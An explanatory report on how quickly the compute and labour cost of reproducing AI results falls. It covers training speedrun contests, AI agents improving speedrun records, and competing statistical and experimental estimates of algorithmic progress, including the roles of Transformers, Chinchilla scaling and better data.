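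Finding these improvements costs far more than the runs themselves. In July, METR (2026) estimated from interviews with two regular contestants that cutting training time by a further 1 per cent takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR calls the estimate highly uncertain. At that rate, halving the training time would take about 1,100 hours of skilled work and cost about $165,000, while halving a 3-minute run saves 60 cents per run. The effort makes financial sense only if the same ideas also work in much larger runs. Once the program is finished, however, anyone can copy it for free.

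### Could one graduate do it in a week?

In a fair test of Yudkowsky's claim, the graduate can use public code, as any graduate would, but must train the model from scratch. He limited only the labour, so the computing cost has to be stated separately.

AlexNet and ResNet-50 both became cheap to repeat well within the five-year deadline. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, describes AlexNet as several months of work in 2012 and a dozen lines of code in a modern framework. Caffe, a free software library from Berkeley, already included a recipe for training it by 2014. Today an H100 could make the original 90 passes through the training data in a few hours for less than $10, even at a twentieth of the speed that DeepSeek's chips reached. ResNet-50 dates from December 2015 and was cheap to train by 2018.

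GPT-2 is the clearest case for separating the cost of labour from the cost of computing, and most of what changed between 2019 and 2026 was the cost of computing. In August 2019, six months after OpenAI announced the model, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, trained their own version using about $50,000 of cloud credit. The work may have taken them more than a week, but it did not require a laboratory. By July 2024, five years and five months after the announcement, one person could repeat the result by running a public program for a day, for $672. By 2026 it took an afternoon and less than $100.

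In Go, the saving depends on whether the person repeating the result has to devise the improvements or can use published code. Wu's 19-day run used at most 13,700 GPU-hours, or $27,000 at $2 an hour, and finishing the same work in a week would have taken about 80 GPUs. Wu spent far longer than a week devising his improvements. But after he published his code in 2019, two years after AlphaGo Zero, a graduate with enough GPUs could have set up the same run in a few days.

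AlphaFold 2 turned five in July 2026. Its code and parameters are public, so anyone can now use it to predict a protein's shape in an afternoon. Training the network as NVIDIA did would cost up to $42,000 at the same rental price, and a graduate would also have to assemble the data and keep a large cluster running. Training therefore passes the labour test only if someone else has already done most of that work.

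These cases support the five-year figure for labour and often suggest a shorter wait. They also show how much the graduate's week of work depends on earlier work by other people. For example, the dozen lines of code that build AlexNet use a library that took many programmers years to write.

How cheap a result becomes also depends on its original cost, and GPT-2 cost only $43,000. If the cost of GPT-4's $40 million final run fell by a factor of 2.5 a year, as GPT-2's did, it would take ten years to reach $4,000, twice the five years claimed.

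### AI agents on the same tasks

Since 2025, people repeating a result have also been able to use AI agents. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it write code, run it, read the results and try again. The speed contest suits agents well because each attempt is short, results are measured by a single number, and they can be compared with past human records.

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, tested whether agents could reproduce 19 steps in that history. Each agent started from the program behind one record and tried to match the next. The score was the share of the human improvement that it recovered:

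share = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If the record had fallen from 10 minutes to 8, an agent that reached 9 minutes would score 0.5. Without hints, no agent averaged more than 0.2. OpenAI's o3-mini achieved the best average, 0.46, when it had pseudocode, a written description and a short paper explaining the change. Some agents built on DeepSeek-R1 did worse with a single kind of hint than with none, apparently because they tried complicated changes and broke the program.

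Small failures also compounded when o3-mini had to build on its own earlier work instead of the human record. It recovered about 60 per cent of the first improvement, 20 per cent of the second and none of the third. The test used models from early 2025 and measured how well they could copy existing improvements, not whether they could invent new ones.

A year later, agents were setting records. In March 2026 Karpathy let agents change nanochat for two days without supervision. According to the Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026), they found about 20 improvements and cut the leaderboard time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. They noticed, for example, a missing scale factor in the attention calculation. In the speed contest, an agent called Station had already discovered that the compiled program was ignoring one of its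 settings, an error that people had overlooked for months. An AI system built by the company Recursive also set the June 2026 record of 77.34 seconds, cutting 3 per cent off the previous best.

Such gains can be expensive. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code spent two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 GPU-hours, they reached 2,930 steps, 2 per cent fewer than the best human result of 2,990. The computing would have cost $28,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, though Prime Intellect used machines that were otherwise idle. By METR's estimate for the main contest, a 2 per cent improvement would take about $5,000 of human labour, excluding the cost of experiments.

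METR made a more careful comparison. It started six agent runs from a record of 85.56 seconds and looked for the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement, which it calls the expenditure horizon. Below that budget, the agent is the better buy. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,000, and by METR's rule $3,000 of human work buys an improvement of about 1.2 per cent. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains, but the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, turned out to be noise when METR repeated their final runs. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, so a set-up that spent less on them would help the agents, though METR doubts that it would raise their best result much.

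Telling a real gain from noise seems to be a large part of the skill. In a later comparison, Prime Intellect gave the agents an estimate of the random variation between runs that was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 attempts, the agent measured the variation itself, and most of the best results came from those attempts. Claude Fable and Claude Opus 5 performed best.

Anthropic reports much larger speedups on its own task, in which a model has to speed up a small training program that runs on an ordinary processor. In Anthropic's tests of its own models, the best ones made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026. The task starts from code with a lot of room for improvement, so a 52-fold speedup there is consistent with gains of 2 or 3 per cent on a program that dozens of people had already refined. Someone repeating an old result is often closer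 to Anthropic's situation, because they start with a slow program and don't need to beat a record.

Improving on the best times in the speed contest is also hard. djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, describes how three Yale students tried a couple of dozen ideas for a class project, some of which came from research sessions with AI models. Dynamic Tanh, a replacement for normalisation that had worked in models with 70 billion parameters, failed at every setting they tried. The one idea that worked took 15 lines of code and saved 0.6 seconds out of 81.8. Still, students could compete at the front of the field with a few rented machines. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, on a similar contest, reports that agents made experiments cheaper and helped more people take part.

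### Which results get repeated

These cases are a biased sample. People repeated AlexNet, AlphaZero and GPT-2 because they were famous, and several of the cheap versions exist only because somebody set up a contest with a clear target. Hernandez and Brown acknowledge that they measured tasks that had received heavy investment and on which most researchers agreed there had been great progress. They expected similar rates on similar tasks but were unsure about other tasks.

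An unbiased test would pick results at random from, say, the leading papers of 2019 and find out what each would cost to repeat now. Nobody appears to have done this. Many of those results would have no repeat cost on record, because nobody has tried to repeat them. Others may still be expensive to repeat, and a list of cheap repetitions leaves those out.

However, the fact that nobody has repeated a result cheaply is only weak evidence that nobody could. Matching GPT-2 with nanochat cost about $290 in October 2025 and $40 five months later on the same kind of machine. For a neglected result, the last published cost may be far above what a determined person would have to pay. The sample therefore probably exaggerates how often results do become cheap, but it is weaker evidence of how often they could.

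Famous results are also unusually easy to copy. They tend to come with public code, a standard data set and an agreed score, and many people have already found the mistakes. A graduate who picked an obscure result from the same year might spend a whole week finding out what the original team had done. Estimates that cover many models reduce this bias, though they can include only models whose developers published enough to measure.

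## How is the fall in training cost measured across many models?

Measuring the fall in training cost across the whole field requires the release date, training compute and capability of many models. Leading companies often keep the compute secret, and few tests of capability stay useful for long, because models soon answer nearly everything correctly. The estimates are therefore based on little data and differ widely. In most of them, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 20 each year. They measure compute in operations, not dollars, so any fall in the price of an operation reduces the training cost further.

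### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

A compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which an improvement cuts the compute needed for the same performance. If a new design reaches the same loss with half the operations, its compute-equivalent gain is 2. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. For example, if a training run uses 10^24 operations and its methods are ten times as efficient as those of 2024, its effective compute is 10^25 operations, which is how many the 2024 methods would have needed for the same performance.

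Catch-up progress is the factor by which the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls each year. If one developer's model scores 50 on a test in 2024 after training with 10^25 operations, and another developer's model gets the same score a year later with 10^24, the factor is 10. Because both training runs took place, the factor can be calculated directly from their compute figures.

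Frontier progress is the yearly gain that better methods give to the most capable systems, with compute held fixed. Suppose the second developer also uses 10^25 operations to train a larger model, which scores 60. To express those ten extra points as a saving in compute, a researcher has to know how many operations the methods of 2024 would have needed to score 60. Nobody has done that training run, and probably nobody will, since a developer with enough compute would use the newer methods. Researchers usually train several smaller models with the old methods instead, plot their scores against compute and extend the line. If the lines for the old and new methods are parallel, the estimate is 10^26 operations and the gain is again a factor of 10. If the new methods benefit more from extra compute, the old ones would need more than 10^26 operations, and the gain is larger at the frontier than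 for less capable models.

The two rates can also differ because a follower knows that the result is possible and can use distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a more capable one. Anson Ho of Epoch AI notes that distillation makes an existing capability cheaper but does not let a developer reach a higher capability than before with the same compute.

### Fitting a line to the cheapest models

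The most direct way to measure catch-up progress is to pick a level of capability and track the least compute that anyone has needed to reach it. Aaron Scher did this for models released between 2023 and 2025 in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), MIRI being the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He took training compute from Epoch AI's database. His measure of capability was the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. For a score of 30, the calculation went as follows:

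1. He listed every model that scored at least 30 and had a reasonably reliable compute estimate. There were 31.
2. He started with the earliest, from 24 December 2024, and kept only models that used less compute than all the earlier ones. Five remained, the last from 10 September 2025.
3. He plotted the base-10 logarithm of compute against release date for these five models and fitted a straight line, which fell by 1.22 a year.
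4. Since 10^1.22 is 16.6, the compute needed to score 30 was falling by a factor of 16.6 a year, or halving about every three months.

The five models span only eight and a half months, during which the trend line falls by a factor of about 7. Extrapolating this to a yearly figure assumes the trend would have continued.

Scher repeated this for levels from 5 to 60. The median result was a factor of 16 a year. A weighted average of the slopes, with weights he chose by judgement, gave 57, which he rounded to 60. His overall estimate, which also drew on earlier studies, was a factor of 20 a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200.

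He checked the result against two models from Alibaba's Qwen series. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. That is equivalent to a 40-fold fall a year in training compute. The newer model reasons at length before it answers, so part of its advantage comes from the computation it does when answering. But the two base models, which had not yet been trained to reason this way, were about equally capable.

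This method can give absurd results when the sample is small. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold fall every month would be a factor of 244 million a year. They fitted the same kind of line to ten bands of capability and got a median fall of a factor of 10 a year, with results ranging from 2 to 400. They considered the method unreliable and put it in an appendix.

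### The dispute over Scher's estimate

Scher's own results varied even more, from a factor of 2.1 a year at level 50 to about 30,000 at level 45. When he included less certain compute estimates, the factor at one level was 2.65 × 10^16. A commenter on his post argued that a method with such results could not be trusted. Scher replied that the spread was a reason to doubt any exact figure, but that even the low results were mostly above the factor of 3 a year he had previously believed.

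The same commenter suspected that most of the result came from two inefficient models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many people believe that their developers used a lot of compute to make up for weaker methods, which would make these models unusually easy to catch up with. The commenter wanted separate rates for catching up with these two models and with the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

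When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. He also noted that levels 30, 35 and 40, where neither model affected the line, gave factors of 17 to 26. The commenter withdrew the claim but said that removing two models had still changed the average noticeably.

Level 45 is a bigger problem for the average. Its line starts with Grok 3, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute, a difference too large to come from a week of improvement in training methods. Leaving out level 45, with Scher's other weights unchanged, lowers the average from 57 to about 25. The median of 16 depends much less on any one level, so it is the better summary of his data.

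Another objection was that the scores may make progress look too fast. Newer developers may tune their models to well-known benchmarks, and test questions may leak into the training text, so a small new model can match the score of a large old one without being as capable. Scher agreed that these were important limitations. The index probably also favours newer models because it includes tasks such as operating software tools, which hardly anyone trained models to do in 2023.

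Scher and the commenter disagreed more about reasoning models, which use extra computation each time they answer. The commenter argued that training compute was no longer a good stand-in for the total cost of a capability. Scher considered reasoning a real improvement in method, and added that the cost of use is usually small for someone planning serious harm, citing a study in which a working cyber exploit cost about $24. Whether training compute is the right measure therefore depends on whether the capability is needed a few times or millions of times.

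Errors in the compute estimates also tend to exaggerate the rate. The method keeps only the model trained with the least compute so far, so a model whose compute is underestimated can set the line. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a factor of about 200 a year because the database had wrong figures for a couple of models. The lines for low scores have a different problem, which is that some earlier models are missing. GPT-4 is the first model in the data at levels 5, 10, 15 and 20, although GPT-3.5 Turbo had already passed level 5, because there is no compute estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The line for level 5 therefore starts with a model that was much more capable than necessary and probably took much more compute to train.

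Despite these objections, the commenter agreed that 3 a year was too low for catch-up progress as Scher defined it.

### Two forecasts

The two also made forecasts that almost agree. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 operations of training. Both forecasts were of the least training compute that any model would have needed to score 65 by 29 September 2026.

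| | Central forecast | 80 per cent interval | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 | 20 |
| Commenter | 3 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 to 1 × 10^24 | 13 |

The commenter expected true catch-up progress to be slower than this forecast implied, because of the problems with benchmark scores.

The deadline has passed, but a current score of 65 can be used to judge the forecasts only if the index still consists of the same ten benchmarks, and Scher expected the benchmarks to change. If harder tests have replaced some of the old ones, scoring 65 now takes a more capable model than it did in 2025. The least compute used to reach that score would then be little evidence of whether either forecast was right.

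Someone could still settle the forecasts by running the ten original benchmarks on small models from 2026. They could also find DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score on the current version of the index and look for the model that matched it with the least training compute. The two tests could give different answers if the versions measure different mixes of skills, and both require compute estimates for the small models. The original benchmarks seem the fairer test of a forecast about a fixed level of capability, but Scher did not mind if the mix changed, because he cared most about the tasks that would matter in late 2026.

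### Fitting a statistical model

A statistical model uses all the data at once instead of a few record-holders at each level. The best-known example is by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. It starts from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a language model's loss from its size and its training data:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grow.

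Better methods make each parameter and each token go further. Ho and colleagues represent this by replacing N and D with an effective model size and an effective amount of data, which grow with the year Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

L = E + A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

If β′ is 0.69, effective data double every year, so a billion tokens in 2023 are worth as much as 8 billion in 2020. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two gains multiply. If T_N and T_D are the times in which effective size and effective data double, effective compute doubles in a time T_C given by

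1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

With doubling times of 24 months for size and 12 months for data, effective compute doubles every 8 months, or grows by a factor of 2.8 a year.

They fitted the formula to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, using each model's loss on Wikipedia articles or on a standard collection of English text. They compared around 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one language model at a time and predicting its loss. The version they chose omits E, which they could not estimate reliably from the data, and gave a doubling time of 6.1 months. The median across versions was 7.5 months, or a factor of 3 a year.

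The uncertainty is large. The preprint gave an interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, but the published version by Ho and colleagues widened it to 2 to 22 months, equivalent to a fall of anywhere from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. One reason for the uncertainty is that developers improved their methods and enlarged their models at the same time, so the data cannot cleanly separate the two effects. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) notes that this kind of model avoids having to choose one level of performance, but needs a lot of data and assumes a scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly true.

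The fitted trend also shows why frontier progress is hard to observe. Extended from 2014 to 2023, it implies that better methods were worth about a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. Yet Ho and colleagues did not find even a 10,000-fold gain from better methods in their data, because nobody in 2014 trained a model with the vast amount of compute needed to observe one.

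### Using families of models

Loss on Wikipedia text is a weak indicator of whether a model can write software, and the 2024 study covers only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Two later studies use broader measures of capability.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines 38 benchmarks and 179 models into one scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(a × (C − D))

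where σ is the sigmoid, C is the model's capability, D is now the benchmark's difficulty and a is a constant for each benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. Two models can then have comparable capabilities even if nobody gave them the same test, provided that other models link the tests together.

The next step relates capability to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

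The constant k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. To estimate k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within each of three Llama families from Meta, since the models in a family share their methods and data. The average was 0.168. With k fixed at that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the yearly fall in compute was

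e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4 a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and nobody has explained why the families differ so much. The main estimate leaves out models known to come from distillation, though including them changed it only from 6 to 5. Scher criticised leaving them out, because followers will normally use existing models to train new ones.

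A simpler regression, which uses all the models to estimate the effects of compute and time together, gave a factor of 20 a year. As in the 2024 study, it is difficult to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured capability by METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would take, that an AI system completes half the time. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, ten times as much training compute went with a time horizon about 2.8 times as long, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.454. The yearly gain from better methods is whatever growth in the time horizon compute does not explain:

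ln(yearly gain) = (yearly growth of ln horizon) / 0.454 − (yearly growth of ln compute)

For example, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows by 1.19 a year on this logarithmic scale. If compute grows fourfold a year, which is 1.39 on the same scale, the remainder is 1.19 / 0.454 − 1.39 = 1.23, or a factor of 3.4 a year. Whitfill and colleagues got 3.5 from their own data, with an interval from 2 to 37. They caution that two families may not represent the rest of the field.

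### How differences between laboratories bias the result

The formula in the 2024 study treats all developers in a given year as equally good. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) argues that this can badly distort the result, because a developer's skill may affect how much data and compute it chooses to use.

If a laboratory with excellent methods trains on 1 trillion tokens and a rival with poor methods reaches the same loss with 10 trillion, a statistical model that ignores the difference in skill will estimate that ten times as much data has no effect. It will then attribute most of the improvement over the years to the passage of time and overestimate how fast methods progress. If the most skilled laboratories instead use the most data, the model will attribute some of the effect of skill to data and underestimate progress.

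Whitfill shows this with a simplified version of the formula that has only the data term. Taking logarithms gives

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year (Y − Y₀) − βε

where β_year is the yearly effect of better methods and ε is how far a laboratory is ahead of or behind the average for its year. The rate of progress is β_year / β. Researchers cannot observe ε, so if it is correlated with D, the fitted β is wrong. Whitfill proves that, under mild conditions, a positive correlation makes the rate too low and a negative one makes it too high. In his simulations, a true rate of 45 per cent a year appeared as 16.5 per cent with a correlation of 0.5 and as 93 per cent with a correlation of −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much he assumed laboratories to differ.

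The direction of the real bias is uncertain, but Whitfill found a hint that the rate estimated by Ho and colleagues is too high. β was about 0.37 in experiments that kept the methods the same, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. If skill explains the whole difference, the logarithm of their yearly factor is about nine times too high, so a factor of 3 would shrink to 1.13.

Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and Ho and colleagues attribute the low β to the range of model sizes in their data. A correction as large as nine also looks implausible given the records of individual results. At a rate of 1.13 a year, the compute needed for a result would fall by a factor of only 1.4 in three years, but the compute needed for English–French translation fell by a factor of 61 between 2014 and 2017. Still, Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 study, calls the criticism potentially devastating.

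The two later studies avoid much of this problem by measuring the effect of compute within individual model families, since the models in a family come from the same laboratory and use the same methods. But their results then depend on a handful of families.

### Controlled experiments

Whitfill's preferred remedy is to run experiments in which the researcher chooses the method and the amount of compute for each training run. The researcher trains an old design at several sizes and plots loss against compute, then does the same with a newer design. At any given loss, the horizontal distance between the two curves is the compute-equivalent gain. To find out which changes matter, the researcher can add or remove them one at a time. Hernandez and Brown's comparison of AlexNet with later image classifiers was an experiment of this kind, though it used a single accuracy target.

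*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes such experiments with language models, comparing Transformers with LSTMs, the leading design for text before Transformers. The gain from using Transformers grew with the size of the training run. Extrapolating to runs of 10^23 operations gives a gain of about 2.2× per year.

Experiments remove the bias from differences in skill, but they are expensive at realistic sizes. The experiments in this study used between 10^13 and 10^18 operations, so the figure for 10^23 relies on extending the curves by a factor of at least 100,000. According to Epoch AI, the study also took its figure for the effect of better data from earlier research instead of testing it, and did not cover later stages of training, such as learning to reason.

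### The estimates compared

The table gives the factor by which the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year.

| Estimate | Method | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Experiments, extended to 10^23 operations | 2.2 | – |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Statistical model, pre-training only | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Statistical model, time horizons | 3.5 | 2–37 |
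| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Statistical model, Llama families | 6 | 1–50 |
| The same | Lines through the cheapest models | 10 | 2–400 |
| The same | Simple regression | 20 | 7–40 |
| Scher, median | Lines through the cheapest models | 16 | 2–30,000 |
| Scher, weighted average | The same | 57 | 2–30,000 |
| Scher, overall view | Judgement | 20 | 2–200 |
| Anson Ho, for Epoch AI | Judgement | 10 | 2–50 |

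The ranges are not directly comparable. The ranges for the two judgements are 80 per cent intervals, and those for the 2024 study, Whitfill and colleagues and the simple regression are 95 per cent intervals. The others mostly show how much the estimate varies between families or levels of capability.

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Scher's figures are for catch-up progress from 2023 to 2025, when followers could use distillation and new ways of training models to reason. The 2024 study covers earlier years and leaves out every stage after pre-training. We would therefore expect Scher's figures to be higher, even if both studies are right.

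Anson Ho's 2026 estimate is meant to cover all stages of training. He concedes that the evidence is poor but thinks it is unlikely to be a coincidence that different approaches all point to a severalfold fall each year. He also compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, with GPT-3, from 2020. The newer model used about as much training compute but did much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies a 2- to 5-fold efficiency gain each year.

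The 2026 estimates that METR reports for GPT-2 are lower still, with the number of operations needed to match the model falling by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year since 2019. These estimates cover only one small model and only pre-training, so they do not contradict a faster rate for recent, more capable models. They are a reason not to apply a factor of 10 or more to every result, especially one that later developers cannot reach by training on the outputs of a better model.

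## Why does the cost fall?

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT examined why the compute needed to reach a given loss has fallen. Most of the gain they could reconstruct came from two changes that save more compute as training runs get larger. A few dozen smaller improvements, such as better starting weights, normalisation layers and optimisers, could also account for a very large fall if their savings multiplied, but the ones the team tested explained little of it. Better data, copying from stronger models, faster code and cheaper chips also lower the cost, though they don't all help the same people.

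### Many small improvements

Gundlach and colleagues replaced the components of a modern 3.6-million-parameter Transformer one at a time, mostly with older alternatives. They then measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

| Change | Factor saved |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
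| Newer (rotary) way of telling the network the order of the tokens | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GELU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

Multiplying the savings from individual improvements exaggerates their combined effect. When the researchers reverted four components of a modern Transformer at once to make an early-style one, the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the early-style version, although the four separate savings multiply to 3.55. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older design for text. The separate savings multiply to 21.7, but the measured factor was 7.9, or 5.9 when calculated from individual training runs instead of fitted curves.

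Their explanation is that the parts of a design are suited to one another. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping only the engine overstates how much engines mattered. Any estimate that changes one component at a time has the same problem.

Some improvements are hard to test in such a small model, so Gundlach and colleagues took their factors from other studies: about 2 for mixture-of-experts layers, up to 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Even with these included, the total at this size is a factor of about 76. The 2024 statistical study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implies a factor of 22,000 for roughly the decade to 2023, almost 300 times as large.

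### Savings that grow with scale

Scale-dependent improvements could fill the gap. These are improvements whose compute-equivalent gain changes with the size of the training run. To look for them, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to the best results of each design:

loss = 1.9 + A / C^α

Here C is training compute, A is a constant and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. The exponent α, which sets how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks, was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's advantage grows as the loss falls. The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Given these exponents, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

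The small improvements, by contrast, barely change the exponent, so they save about the same proportion at any size the researchers tested. The early-style Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one's, and switching from gradient descent to AdamW also left the exponent almost unchanged.

Because of scale-dependence, the measured yearly rate of progress depends on which older method is used as the baseline. Suppose that the whole field had switched to Transformers in 2018 and then invented nothing, but had kept enlarging its training runs. Each year's largest model would show rapid improvement in methods when compared with an LSTM, but none when compared with a 2018 Transformer. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the same series of models shows progress of 63 per cent a year against LSTMs and zero against ordinary Transformers.

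Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that this is how the 2024 study arrived at a threefold gain each year. A commenter on his post was less sure, because the study's data include models of different sizes from the same years, which should in principle separate the effect of compute from that of time. But the commenter agreed that the results are very noisy.

### Model size and training text

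The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide a training budget between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. With 100 times as much compute, Kaplan's rule makes the model 29 times larger and the text 3.5 times longer, while Hoffmann's makes each 10 times larger.

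The formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use show how much compute Kaplan's rule wastes. For a run of 10^22 operations, the rule gives a model with 41 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens, whereas the best division is about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens. Dividing compute in the best way would match the loss of Kaplan's model with 3.4 times less compute. The saving is only a factor of 1.2 at 10^20 operations but 18 at 10^24. Kaplan's team had studied small models, for which the error hardly mattered. Finding it required a series of expensive large runs, but anyone can now apply the correction for free.

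Gundlach and colleagues extended all their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023:

| Source of the gain since the LSTM | Factor |
|---|---|
| Transformers, with Kaplan's proportions | 352 |
| Chinchilla proportions | 3.7 |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The factors multiply, so the researchers compare their logarithms. Measured this way, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88 per cent of the total. The total corresponds to a factor of about 2.1 a year and is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. An earlier version of the paper, quoted in the online discussion *we run out of data in 2028-2031*, gave a total of 6,930 and a share of 89 per cent.

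The share is much more reliable than the total, because the total depends on extending the LSTM curve far beyond the largest LSTM in the experiments, which had 20.5 million parameters. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger, with the measured loss at 10^16 operations unchanged, the total could be as low as 485 or as high as 35,860, but the two changes would still account for most of it in both cases. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning LSTMs at scale than tuning Transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The Chinchilla figure assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule, but for many models nobody knows whether they did.

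Some gains that were treated as fixed probably grow with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which mixture-of-experts layers save more at larger scales. The estimated gain is a factor of 7 at 10^22 operations in one study and a factor of 20 at only 10^20 in the other. The estimates disagree, but both are well above the fixed factor of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues assumed.

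If these results hold, small developers have gained much less from better methods than large ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 operations the total gain since the LSTM may be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give in ten years. Forethought, using the earlier version's figures, estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months for developers who kept enlarging their training runs and about every 13 months for someone who stayed at 10^18 operations. The cost of repeating a result may therefore fall quickly while repeating it still requires a large run, and more slowly once a small run is enough.

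A small team would also struggle to discover such methods, since the methods may have only a modest advantage at any size the team can afford to test. Conversely, Anson Ho of Epoch AI cites an OpenAI researcher who worked on GPT-4.5 and saw many ideas that looked good in small runs fail in large ones.

### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues kept the training text the same throughout, but Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better training data is the main cause of recent gains. His best example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same design and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training text, which is larger and more closely resembles the tasks people test. He also points to Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell human-written training examples and had revenues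 of around $1 billion each.

Millidge said he was arguing from experience, without detailed evidence. He suggested training old and new designs on old and new data to see which mattered more. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports a small version of this test. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one published training recipe and one public collection of text, then trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 operations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the compute needed for the same score by a factor of 12.0, and updating the recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

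Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores. But multiplying the separate compute savings, 12.0 and 3.7, gives a factor of 44 over six years, whereas updating both together saved a factor of 15, or 1.57 a year. Multiplying separate gains also overstates the combined gain for the components of a Transformer.

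This experiment is compatible with the one by Gundlach and colleagues, though their main results seem to conflict. Patel and Han began with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so they could not have found the gain from adopting that architecture, the largest in the other study. They also measured test scores, while Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on a fixed collection of web text, and exam-like training data does little to reduce that loss. In the discussion of Millidge's essay, a co-author of the MIT paper denied that the paper attributes the unexplained remainder to data and stressed that the relationship between loss and performance on real tasks is poorly understood.

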